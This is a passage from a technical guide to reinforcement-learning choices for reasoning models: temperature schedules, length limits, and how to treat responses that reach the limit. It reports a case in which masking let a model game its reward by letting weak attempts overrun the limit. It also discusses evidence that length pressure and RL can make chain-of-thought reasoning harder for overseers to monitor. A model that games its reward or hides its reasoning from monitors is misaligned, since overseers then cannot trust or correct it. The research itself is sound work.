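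Mixing temperatures is therefore more useful for limiting the harm from a poorly chosen temperature than for improving on a good one. In a second experiment, with a distilled 1.5B model and temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the mixture's pass@1 was between those of the two constant temperatures. Its pass@128 was higher than at a constant 1.2, so mixing may help when variety matters.

### Learning the temperature from reward

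Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, use the rewards to choose a temperature for each training step. Their algorithm, TAMPO, keeps a probability for each of ten candidate temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. After a warm-up at 1.0, each step runs as follows.

1. Draw a temperature and sample all the rollouts at it.
2. Score the rollouts and update the model as usual.
3. Compute how likely each rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures, and convert the results into weights that sum to 1.
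4. Multiply the weights by the rollout's advantage, average over the batch, and add the result to a running average for each temperature.
5. Convert the running averages into new probabilities.

The third step needs no extra rollouts because it only divides the same logits by different temperatures. Higher temperatures gain probability if rollouts with many unlikely tokens tend to succeed, and lose it if those rollouts tend to fail.

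A 1.5B distilled model trained with TAMPO for 200 steps averaged 44.5% on pass@1 and 63.8% on pass@8 over five maths benchmarks. Training at the best constant temperature, 1.5, gave 42.6% and 62.1%. Raising the temperature linearly from 0.9 to 1.5 gave 42.8% and 59.7%, the lowest pass@8 of all the trained models.

However, TAMPO replaces one setting that needs tuning with two, and changing either one can lower its pass@1 below that of the best constant temperature. Reducing the weight of new data in the running average from 0.05 to 0.01 cut pass@1 to 41.6%, and always using the most probable temperature, instead of sampling one, cut it to 40.9%.

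TAMPO's learned temperature started near 1.3 and gradually fell, whereas An and colleagues and Liao and colleagues raise theirs during training. The difference may arise because TAMPO's rule favours temperatures at which recent successes were likely. As the model sharpens, its successes consist increasingly of the tokens it ranks highest, which are most likely at low temperatures. The model would not necessarily learn the most at those temperatures.

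*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to set the temperature for each token. Before each token, the network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or samples a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. Training then uses the rollout's advantage to update the two separately, the model with the temperatures held fixed and the small network with the tokens held fixed.

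Accuracy was lower without the decision whether to change the temperature. On a 4B model, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 50.8% with the full method, 49.4% with one learned temperature per prompt, and 47.9% with a new temperature at every token. Averaged over many problems, the learned temperature fell over the course of a response, much as in Exploratory Annealed Decoding. In individual solutions, it rose and fell repeatedly, with high values at words such as "assume" and "consider" and low values during calculations. Harder problems also got higher temperatures.

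### Training the effect into the weights

All these methods change only how the model is sampled and leave its own distribution sharp. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead flatten that distribution in *Internalize the Temperature*. After entropy has collapsed, they pause reinforcement learning and train the model to match a copy of its own output probabilities at a temperature of 1.2. They call this policy reheating. They then resume reinforcement learning at a temperature of 1.

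In the three-token example, the model's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the target probabilities at temperature 1.2 are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. The main version of the method changes each token's logit in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability, so the first logit falls and the other two rise. This update doesn't use the reward, and the target keeps the tokens in the same order.

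The team tested this on Qwen3 base models of 4B and 8B, with averages over five maths benchmarks and eight attempts per problem.

| After entropy collapse | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at temperature 1 | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| Raise the sampling temperature to 1.2 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| Reheat the weights, then continue at 1 | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

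Raising the sampling temperature alone gave more than two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. Reheating the weights added another 0.6 to 0.7 points to accuracy and somewhat more to pass@8. It took an extra 15–17% of the reinforcement learning time.

Reheating has to be stopped at the right time because the team recomputes the target from the current model at every step, so the target keeps getting flatter. They started from an entropy below 0.08 nats and stopped once it had passed 0.12, which took 6 steps for the 4B model and 15 for the 8B model. In a longer test on the 8B model, entropy began to rise uncontrollably around step 16 and reached about 2.5 nats by step 31. On a base model that had not collapsed, it passed 7 nats by step 17. Teacher temperatures of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 gave nearly identical results on a collapsed model, so the stopping point needs more care than the temperature.

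### Comparison with a well-chosen constant temperature

Zhou and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested three of the methods and three constant temperatures on Qwen3 base models under the same conditions. They averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks and pass@8 over three.

| Temperature | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B pass@8 | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
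| Constant 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| Constant 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| Exploratory Annealed Decoding | 29.4 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
| TAMPO | 28.3 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Learned for each token | 30.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |

Exploratory Annealed Decoding gives about the same accuracy as a constant temperature of 1.2, and TAMPO gives lower accuracy. *Internalize the Temperature* also found that TAMPO's strategy gave lower accuracy than raising the temperature to 1.2. Both methods had looked better in the papers that introduced them.

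Only the per-token method clearly beats the constant temperatures, and the team that proposed it also ran the comparison. The team tested each model with the temperature strategy used to train it, so some of the 4B model's five-point lead in pass@8 may come from better sampling during the test rather than from what the model learned.

The constant baselines probably did not use the best constant temperature either. In this comparison and in Dang and colleagues' experiments, the highest constant temperature tested had the best average accuracy of the constants, or tied for it, so a higher one might have done better. Liao and colleagues compared their scheduler only with a constant temperature of 1.

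None of these experiments used a model larger than 8B parameters, and several were short. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 steps, whereas An and colleagues observed the shift in their temperature zones after 800 steps. Short runs reveal little about whether a schedule helps late in training.

Of these methods, holding entropy steady has the strongest evidence of improving exploration rather than just speeding up learning, because its advantage over a constant temperature grew with the number of attempts. Exploratory Annealed Decoding's shrinking lead suggests that much of its benefit is faster learning. A team with a limited budget would do better to try a higher constant temperature first, then raise it in stages if entropy and pass@k fall.

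## Choosing the length limit

A length limit makes a model's responses shorter even when the reward has no term for length. Responses cut off at the limit get a reward of 0, the same as wrong answers, unless the trainer masks them. Suppose six rollouts in a group of eight would reach the right answer without a limit, but three of those six are cut off first. The three that finish get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. Under the group-relative rule, each finished solution gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five responses gets −0.77, including the three whose reasoning was sound. Those three differ from the finished solutions only in length, so the update favours whatever kept the finished solutions short.

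Below the limit, length makes no difference to the reward. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 7,000. But response lengths vary, and a model whose responses average 7,000 tokens will often run past 8,192. The average length has to fall well below the limit before nearly all responses finish.

The strength of this pressure depends on how a team averages the loss. Under the original GRPO rule, each token in a failed response of 8,192 tokens counts a quarter as much as each token in a failed response of 2,048. Averaging over all tokens in the batch, as He and colleagues at Skywork did in the runs described below, weights tokens equally regardless of response length, so over-length responses contribute more to the update.

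### Finishing more often and answering better

He and colleagues separate the two ways in which a model can earn more reward under a limit. Let r be 1 if a response y to prompt x is correct and 0 otherwise, and let L be the limit. Over-length responses earn 0, so only responses that finish contribute to the expected reward for the prompt:

E[r] = E[r × 1(|y| ≤ L)] = p(x) × a(x)

Here 1(|y| ≤ L) equals 1 if the response fits within the limit and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that a response finishes, and a(x) is the accuracy of the responses that do. Training maximises the average of p(x) × a(x) over all prompts.

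A model can earn more reward just by finishing more of its responses within the length limit. If half of its finished responses are correct and the share that finishes rises from 60% to 90%, the expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.45 without any improvement in its answers.

Something close to this happened when He and colleagues trained a 7B R1-distilled model with a limit of 8K tokens. At first, about 40% of responses hit the limit. Overall training accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because that share dropped steeply. Accuracy on finished responses fell sharply over the same steps, then began to recover slowly.

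The fall in accuracy among finished responses doesn't prove that the model reasoned worse, because those responses also came from a different mix of problems. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The model always finishes the easy ones and gets 80% right. It finishes only 20% of its attempts at the hard ones and gets 30% of those right. Overall, 60% of its responses finish, and 72% of the finished ones are correct. If it then learns to finish 80% of its hard attempts, still getting 30% of those right, 90% of all responses finish but only 58% of the finished ones are correct. The average reward has risen from 0.43 to 0.52, and the accuracy of finished responses to each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

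The Skywork curves average over whole training batches, so this shift and a real loss of quality can look the same in them. A team can tell them apart by logging the share of finished responses and their accuracy separately for fixed sets of easy and hard prompts. Masking over-length responses removes the reward for finishing sooner but causes other problems (see the next section).

### Why hard problems suffer most

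In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how far a length limit alone can shorten responses. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model on 40,000 competition maths problems with no length term in the reward. They gave each run a different limit and marked responses that exceeded it as wrong.

| Limit in training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
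|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.9 | 71.6 | 43.3 | 83.9 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| 8,192 | 24.8 | 70.9 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| 6,144 | 20.2 | 66.2 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 52.3 | 2,009 |
| 4,096 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 77.7 | 49.4 | 1,646 |

The first reduction, to a limit of 8,192 tokens, shortened the average response by 71% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Reducing the limit to 6,144 saved only another 906 tokens per response and lowered accuracy by a further 3.0 points. Going down to 4,096 saved another 363 tokens and lowered accuracy by another 2.9 points.

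At the lowest limit, accuracy fell by a third of its original value on AIME, the hardest of the four tests, and by 7% on MATH-500. The AMC score fell almost as many points as the AIME score (9.4 against 9.7), but from a much higher starting score. AIME has so few problems that small differences between its scores, such as the one between the two lower limits, mean little.

The lengths of the original model's responses explain much of this pattern. More than 75% of its responses to AIME problems were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. When many responses exceed the limit, a poor method can earn more reward than a good one. If careful reasoning is right 60% of the time but fits within the limit in only 10% of attempts, it earns an average reward of 0.06. A quick guess that is right 15% of the time and always fits earns 0.15, so training favours guessing. A model that learns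 to be brief on easy problems can also become brief on hard ones.

Much of the loss of accuracy seems to come from giving long correct solutions no reward, rather than from short answers alone. Liu and colleagues also trained the model with a limit of 16,384 tokens and a bonus for correct responses shorter than 2,048 tokens, so long correct solutions still earned a smaller reward. Responses averaged 2,895 tokens, about as short as with the plain 8,192-token limit, but the model scored higher, at 57.1% overall and 29.2% on AIME.

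The drop in score was smaller for a larger model. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average score of a 7B model from the same family fell from 73.3% to 72.2%, while its responses shrank from 8,213 tokens to 3,598.

An 8K limit doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, even for the 1.5B model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* started from the same model, kept the limit at about 8K for most of its training, and reports an average improvement of 14.7% on maths benchmarks. The two projects differ in temperature, data and algorithm, any of which could explain the different results. Training duration could also explain them, since NVIDIA's training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, and a much shorter run may end while the model is still mostly learning to finish its answers within the limit.

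### Starting long or raising the limit in stages

A team can change the length limit during training. He et al. compared two schedules on the 7B distilled model, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. One run had a limit of 16K tokens throughout, and the other started at 8K and switched to 16K at step 540. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The second run caught up within roughly 500 steps of the switch. It took about 100 fewer training hours over 1,000 steps because its responses were much shorter before the switch and for a while afterwards.

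A model that has learned to be brief under a short limit can still learn longer solutions later. In this comparison, response length and accuracy both began to rise as soon as the limit did. The Skywork team saw the same pattern when training its Math-7B model in three stages. The first stage, with an 8K limit, cut the average response on AIME 2024 from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K, with similar accuracy, although the test allowed 32K. In the two later stages, the responses grew longer and more accurate.

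This reassurance applies mainly to models that can already write long solutions. The model that Skywork started from had learned to do so from DeepSeek-R1, so the first stage suppressed a skill that the second stage could restore. A base model with no training on example answers usually starts with short responses, as Qwen3-4B did. A low limit matters little to such a model at first but hinders it later, when its solutions would otherwise keep getting longer.

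*Scaling Up RL* shows that a model can keep improving through long training before it needs a higher length limit. The NVIDIA team kept the limit at about 8K tokens for seven of its eight successive runs. Responses became shorter at the start of the first run, then lengthened again as validation scores improved. In the second run, scores kept rising while response length stayed roughly constant.

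The last run raised the limit to 16K, and the model adapted quickly. It improved only marginally on hard maths problems such as AIME, but more in other domains. The team also halved the number of rollouts per prompt, from 32 to 16, which may have reduced the improvement. Validation used the same length limit as training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra room during the test.

With enough computing power, a longer limit can lead to a better final model. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model with limits of about 14K and 32K tokens and fitted a curve to each run's pass rate R as a function of compute C:

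R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The longer limit slowed early progress (lower B, higher C_mid) but raised the ceiling A. The 32K run eventually overtook the shorter-limit run on both held-out training problems and separate benchmarks.

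Which limit is better therefore depends on the compute budget. In an invented example, suppose both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30. The short-limit run has a ceiling of 0.60, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. The long-limit run has a ceiling of 0.65, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.5. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.54 for the short-limit run and 0.48 for the long-limit run, so a team that stopped both runs there would choose the short limit despite its lower ceiling. The long-limit run overtakes the short-limit run shortly before 12,000 GPU-hours.

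Raising the limit in stages might combine the fast start with the higher ceiling, but Khatri and colleagues compared only constant limits. Their limit also works differently from Skywork's. When the model reasons for too long, they make it stop and answer, so a long attempt can still earn a reward. This probably puts less pressure on the model to be brief, so the curves may not predict what happens when a trainer counts over-length responses as failures.

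### Setting the first limit and deciding when to raise it

Before training, a team can sample the starting model with a high length limit and measure how long its correct responses are, separately for easy and hard prompts. The average length over all responses is a poor guide because wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones.

Liu and colleagues set target lengths for a length bonus with a simple calculation that is also useful for thinking about a limit. They multiply the share of responses that fit within a given length by the number of correct responses expected in a group, and find the shortest length at which the product is at least 1. For groups of eight, they assume at least six correct responses on easy prompts, three on medium ones and one on hard ones. The target length must therefore fit at least a sixth of the responses to easy prompts, a third of those to medium prompts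 and all of those to hard prompts.

No practical limit fits every response to the hardest prompts, but a limit chosen from the overall length distribution can be far too low for them. For example, a model might answer a hard prompt correctly one time in eight without a limit, but only a quarter of its responses might fit within the limit. If correct responses are as likely to fit as wrong ones, about one response in 32 will be both correct and finished. A group of eight then has only a 22% chance of containing a success. A team with a low limit could leave such prompts out until a later stage, when the model can earn rewards on them.

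He and colleagues wait until performance levels off before switching to a longer limit. At the start of each new stage, they also remove the prompts that the model always solved in the previous stage, so the additional tokens go to problems it can still learn from.

The share of over-length responses is a warning sign, but it has no single safe value. The Skywork run started with about 40% of responses over the limit and recovered. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the share started above 45% and was still above 10% after 200 steps. But the initial recipe of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the share rose past 10%. The direction of change seems to matter more than the level. A falling share early in a run means the model is adapting to the limit, but a rise later in the run needs an explanation.

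Responses may be reaching the limit because the model has found longer solutions that work, in which case it needs a higher limit. But in the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, response length jumped because the model kept repeating its answer and didn't end the response. A higher limit would only have allowed more repetition. Reading a few dozen over-length responses is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

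### Checking, backtracking and other habits

To see what disappears from shorter responses, Liu and colleagues took 16 responses to each AIME 2024 problem at different points in training. They counted seven words and phrases that often signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". As responses became shorter, these expressions became rarer relative to the amount of text with every method compared, including the plain limit of 8,192 tokens. Later in training, the expressions became more common again, while the responses stayed short.

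Such counts are a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. The team therefore had GPT-4.1 mini label the behaviours in responses from a model trained with a length bonus. Backtracking, in which the model abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point, fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares for verifying results and working through cases stayed about the same, and the share for setting subgoals rose slightly.

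The model can check its work less often even when the share is stable. If a response shrinks to a third of its length and the number of labelled behaviours falls in proportion, it contains only a third as many checks. A hard limit might also affect backtracking differently from a bonus for brevity. A response that takes a wrong path, recovers and reaches the right answer too late earns nothing under a hard limit but still earns most of the reward under a bonus.

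Some of the lost backtracking was clearly useless. The original 1.5B model backtracked repeatedly when asked for 1 + 1, whereas a model trained with one of the length bonuses answered directly. The AIME score of the model in the labelling experiment also rose from 28.9% to 31.5% after training, so most of its earlier backtracking was unnecessary. However, AIME accuracy fell with the plain limit, which suggests that training also removed some useful reasoning.

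### Whether shorter reasoning is less informative

Length pressure can make a model harder to monitor even when its accuracy doesn't fall. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. If training removes every step that the model can do without writing it down, the answer may stay correct while the reader learns less about how the model reached it.

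No public experiment appears to isolate the effect of a length limit on monitorability. The closest evidence comes from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, in which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and from 0 to 4 on legibility to a human reader. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

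| Test | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell on all three tests and kept falling between steps 100 and 200, but they remained high. The comparison is with the same model before training, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the penalty and how much from 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A penalty also differs from a limit, because it can make a 3,000-token solution less rewarding than a 2,000-token one, while a limit of 8,192 tokens affects neither.

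*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. That result concerns how much a finished model reasons when someone uses it, so it may not hold for a model that writes less because of its training.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. They used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Reinforcement learning can increase that control, which makes monitoring less reliable. But the headline findings cover reinforcement learning as a whole and don't isolate the effect of length limits.

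Short reasoning can still be informative. After the length penalty, Anwar and colleagues trained the model further with a reward for reasoning that makes its final output easier to predict. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings, so the loss was harder to undo on difficult maths. A team that relies on reading its model's reasoning could rate samples for coverage and legibility before and after each change of limit, because accuracy and average length would not reveal a loss of monitorability.

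## Handling responses that reach the limit

Giving every over-length response a failing reward penalizes sound reasoning along with poor reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced several widely used changes to GRPO, argues that this adds noise to the reward. The four main ways to handle these responses each teach the model something different.

- Failing teaches the model to finish sooner.
- Masking does nothing directly to discourage the model from running over the limit.
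- A length penalty lowers the reward as a response nears the limit, so the model learns to finish with room to spare.
- A forced ending inserts text telling the model to stop reasoning and answer, so the model learns to answer from unfinished reasoning.

Some teams deliberately give long responses no reward, even when they are correct. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to a correct response within a set number of tokens and 0 to everything else. It builds on a finding that this rule can match the best known trade-offs between accuracy and length when paired with a suitable update objective. In other projects, the pressure to be brief is a side effect of a limit set for another reason. *PAEC* (2026) limited responses to 3,072 tokens to save computing power. About a tenth of responses reached the limit at first, and that share fell as the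 model adapted.

### Two forms of masking

A masked response has an advantage of zero, but its reward can still affect the advantages of the other responses in the group. The trainer can either count that reward as zero when computing the group's mean and standard deviation or exclude it from both.

The group of eight from the previous section has three correct responses, two wrong ones and three that reached the limit. If the trainer keeps the over-length responses in the average with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.48. If the trainer excludes them, the remaining five rewards have a mean of 3/5 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The last row shows a harsher penalty, in which an over-length response gets −1 and a wrong answer gets 0.

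| Treatment | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each over-length response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask, keep in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Mask, exclude from the average | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Fail with a reward of −1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |

Excluding over-length responses from the average makes the advantages of the five finished responses sum to zero, so finishing brings no benefit in itself. If the over-length responses stay in the average, they lower it, and the advantages of the finished responses sum to +2.32. The update then favours finishing, even though it never penalises an over-length response directly. The harsher penalty, which scores an over-length response below a wrong answer, encourages the model to guess.

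The expected update makes the difference precise. As before, p is the probability that a response to a given prompt finishes, and a is the accuracy of the responses that do. Let ∇a and ∇p be the changes to the weights that raise a and p fastest. For a large group, and without the division by the standard deviation, the average update is:

| Treatment | Average update |
|---|---|
| Fail | p∇a + a∇p |
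| Mask, keep in the average | p∇a + (1 − p)a∇p |
| Mask, exclude from the average | p∇a |

All three treatments put equal pressure on the model to be accurate when it finishes a response, but they differ in how much pressure they put on it to finish. If 40% of responses reach the limit, masking those responses but keeping them in the average creates 40% as much pressure to finish as failing them does. If 5% reach it, masking creates 5% as much. Excluding them creates no pressure to finish, so the model can raise its accuracy on finished responses by letting its least promising attempts run past the limit, where they no longer count.

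### Penalties that start before the limit

*DAPO* also proposes a soft penalty, which Khatri and colleagues write as

R_length = clip( (L_max − |y|) / L_cache − 1, −1, 0 )

where |y| is the length of the response, L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of the penalty zone. Khatri and colleagues tested it with a limit of 14K tokens and a zone of 2K. The penalty is zero up to 12K tokens, −0.5 at 13K and −1 at 14K.

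The length penalty applies only to correct responses, which otherwise earn +1, while wrong ones earn −1. A correct response of 13K tokens earns 0.5, and one that ends just before the limit earns about 0, still well above the −1 for a wrong one. If correct responses earned 1 and wrong ones 0, the same penalty would make a correct response at the limit earn no more than a wrong one.

The penalty also affects groups in which every response is correct, which would otherwise have no effect on the update. If one response in a group of eight loses 0.05 to the penalty, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had lost the whole reward. Khatri and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a small penalty changes the advantage only slightly.

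The length beyond which responses start to lose reward matters, but it does not need to be set precisely. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B maths model without checking its answers. They rewarded correct formatting and responses close to a target length, set as a fraction of the 3,072-token limit. Targets between 40% and 80% gave similar average accuracy on three benchmarks, from 55.4% to 57.4%. Responses quickly grew to the limit when the target was 100%. When it was 10%, they kept shrinking, and accuracy eventually fell.

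Xin and colleagues also tried supplementing the reward for a correct answer with one that rose steadily with response length. By step 54, 52.9% of responses reached the limit, and accuracy dropped sharply. Any reward for longer reasoning therefore has to start falling before the limit.

A soft penalty can also shorten responses too much. *VL Norm* (2025) compared masking and a soft penalty with a 2,048-token zone against a baseline with neither, using a 3B model and a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Neither method helped. Masking led to the longest responses. The penalty led to the shortest, and *VL Norm* says their shortness limited exploration and performance.

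### Forcing the model to answer

Khatri and colleagues instead interrupt reasoning that runs too long. At a random point between 10K and 12K tokens, they insert "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." and a marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has up to 2K tokens for its solution. They vary the point of interruption so that the model learns to cope with different lengths.

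In the group of eight above, the three over-length responses would then get a chance to answer. If two of them answered correctly, the group would have five successes, each with an advantage of +0.77, and three failures, each with −1.29. Two sound but slow attempts would be rewarded instead of penalized. However, a lucky guess after an interruption also reinforces all the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning was aimless. The loss should exclude the inserted phrase because the model didn't generate those tokens.

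When Khatri and colleagues replaced interruptions with the soft penalty in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, performance did not improve. The estimated performance ceilings differed by at most 0.02, which they consider within the margin of error. The choice can therefore depend on how the model will be used. Interruptions suit a model whose users will also cut it off at a token budget, while the penalty teaches the model to stop on its own.

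Some responses run over the limit even after an interruption. In Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, these made up less than 5% of responses for over 90% of the 8B model's training. For a much larger model, they stayed below 2%, perhaps because it follows the instruction to stop more reliably. In less stable recipes with 768 responses per batch, shares of 10–15% typically led to a decline that the run did not recover from without intervention. Khatri and colleagues link this partly to having fewer usable responses. A run with a larger batch remained stable when the share approached 7%.

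### Conflicting results on masking

He et al. compared failing responses that reached the limit with both forms of masking them, using the 7B R1-distilled model with an 8K-token limit and 16 rollouts per prompt. Their results match the expected updates described above.

| Treatment | Share of responses reaching the limit | Accuracy of finished responses | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
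| Fail | Falls | Drops sharply at first | Rises |
| Mask, keep in the average | Falls more slowly | Drops sharply at first | Rises |
| Mask, exclude from the average | Rises steadily | Rises | Falls |

Masking with exclusion raised the accuracy of finished responses, as intended, but the model solved fewer training problems overall. He and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. When they tested all three models on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K tokens, which let nearly every response finish, the models had the same accuracy. The model trained with over-length responses marked as failures, without masking, needed far fewer tokens, so the team used no masking in its final recipe.

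For AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, Liu and colleagues tested masking at four successive limits. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better. The table gives scores from the 32K stage, measured with two different limits during testing.

| Training at 32K | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
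|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With masking | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without masking | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With masking | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without masking | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference at 32K to shorter responses, which fit more easily within the limit. The maths scores support this, since doubling the test limit shrinks the gaps from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3. But the gap on LiveCodeBench v6 stays at about three points, so a lack of room can't fully explain the difference.

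The two teams disagree about the 8K limit, and neither result settles the disagreement. They used different starting models and prompts, and the AceReason report doesn't specify whether masked responses counted in the group average. The AceReason team also started each later stage from a model trained with masking, so their comparison doesn't show whether the benefit at 8K would have lasted. In the staged Skywork runs described earlier, marking responses that reached the 8K limit as failures did not hold back later training.

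Experiments on Qwen3-8B and its base version fit the AceReason pattern, since masking over-length responses helped substantially at an 8K limit but much less at 20K. This may be because different kinds of responses reached each limit. At 8K, many contained coherent reasoning that needed more room, so failing them would have punished good work. At 20K, more of them were repetitive or failed to stop, so masking mostly removed deserved penalties. With masking, responses became longer at 20K but shorter at 8K.

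For coding models, Li and colleagues tried a compromise between masking all over-length responses and masking none. They mask an over-length response with a fixed probability, and only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. Masked responses still count in the group average. Masking all over-length responses made performance rise quickly and then decline, while masking a smaller share gave slower progress but a higher peak. Their selective method was more stable than masking all or none.

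More masking also made responses longer and less diverse. Masking only 30% of eligible responses increased response length about as fast as masking all of them.

### Responses that never stop

Some responses reach the limit because the model doesn't produce the end token after completing its answer. This happened in the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, for which the NVIDIA team had added instruction-following tasks to the training data. In the fourth and fifth runs, the team penalised responses that did not end properly, and response length fell modestly. They did not continue the third run without the penalty for comparison, so the size of the penalty's effect is uncertain.

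A scoring rule that gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the text can make this failure more likely, because the model gains nothing by stopping. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, compared two formatting rules. When the rule required only markers around the reasoning, length rose rapidly while the reward stagnated, and the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The other rule also required markers around the answer and an end token right after them. Responses that failed to stop received no credit, which prevented the runaway growth.

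Repetition is hard to unlearn once it begins. In a loop, the next token is almost certain, so the update described in the first section barely changes its logit. With a probability of 0.999 and an advantage of −0.58, the logit falls by only 0.0006η, compared with 0.53η for the unlikely token in that section's example. These small changes can add up over the thousands of tokens in a long loop. But the penalty has more effect on each token before the loop, where other tokens still have substantial probability. It therefore makes sense to intervene when loops first appear, before they become common.

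In the Qwen3 experiments, masking lowered the share of over-length responses that were repetitive, although it seems like the wrong treatment for repetitive responses because it removes the penalty. This may mean that the models learned to stop more reliably. But masking also led to longer responses at the 20K limit. If more responses with sound reasoning reached that limit, the repetitive share would fall even if the number of loops stayed the same. The number of loops per thousand rollouts is therefore a better measure than their share of over-length responses.

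The test for repetition also has to be chosen carefully. Taken literally, Li and colleagues' comparison of two 128-token blocks detects a repeated 32-token sentence, because 128 is a multiple of 32, but misses a repeated 50-token paragraph, because the two blocks start at different points in it. A count of repeated word sequences would catch both.

### Choosing a treatment

The published evidence supports the following procedure for exact sampling, though it doesn't establish precise thresholds. Under truncated sampling, masking responses that reach the limit moves entropy in the opposite direction from scoring them as failures, so the choice also affects stability (see the section on consistency between sampler and learner).

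1. Before choosing a treatment, sample a few hundred rollouts. Measure the share that reaches the limit and how many of those are repetitive. Read some of the others to see whether they were making progress.
2. If most over-length responses are repetitive, fail them at any limit. Give credit only to responses that end properly. Don't raise the limit until the repetition is under control.
3. If most contain sound reasoning and the limit is about 8K to 16K, the choice depends on what comes next. Failing is the simpler option if the limit will rise later and shorter responses are welcome. If accuracy on a fixed set of easy prompts drops and doesn't recover, mask the non-repetitive responses but keep them in the group average.
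4. At about 24K or more, fail over-length responses by default. The AceReason results show no benefit from masking at 24K and some harm at 32K.
5. If more than about 10% of responses still reach the limit after the model has had time to adapt, failing alone isn't enough. Raise the limit if the extra reasoning leads to correct answers. In *Ring-Zero*, responses were nearly twice as long with a 32K limit as with a 16K limit, for only a marginal gain in reward. If a higher limit brings little or costs too much, use a forced ending or a soft penalty.
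6. With any form of masking, track overall training accuracy as well as the accuracy of finished responses. If overall accuracy falls while more responses reach the limit, return to failing them.

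## Keeping the learner consistent with the sampler

Sampler mismatch occurs when the sampler applies a setting that the learner ignores. Typically, the inference software draws tokens with top-k, top-p or a temperature other than 1, while the update computes each token's probability from the unmodified logits. Because of this mismatch, masking over-length responses under truncated sampling can drive entropy toward zero, and scoring them as failures can make it explode. Either choice has almost no effect on entropy under exact sampling.

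### How a mismatch biases the update

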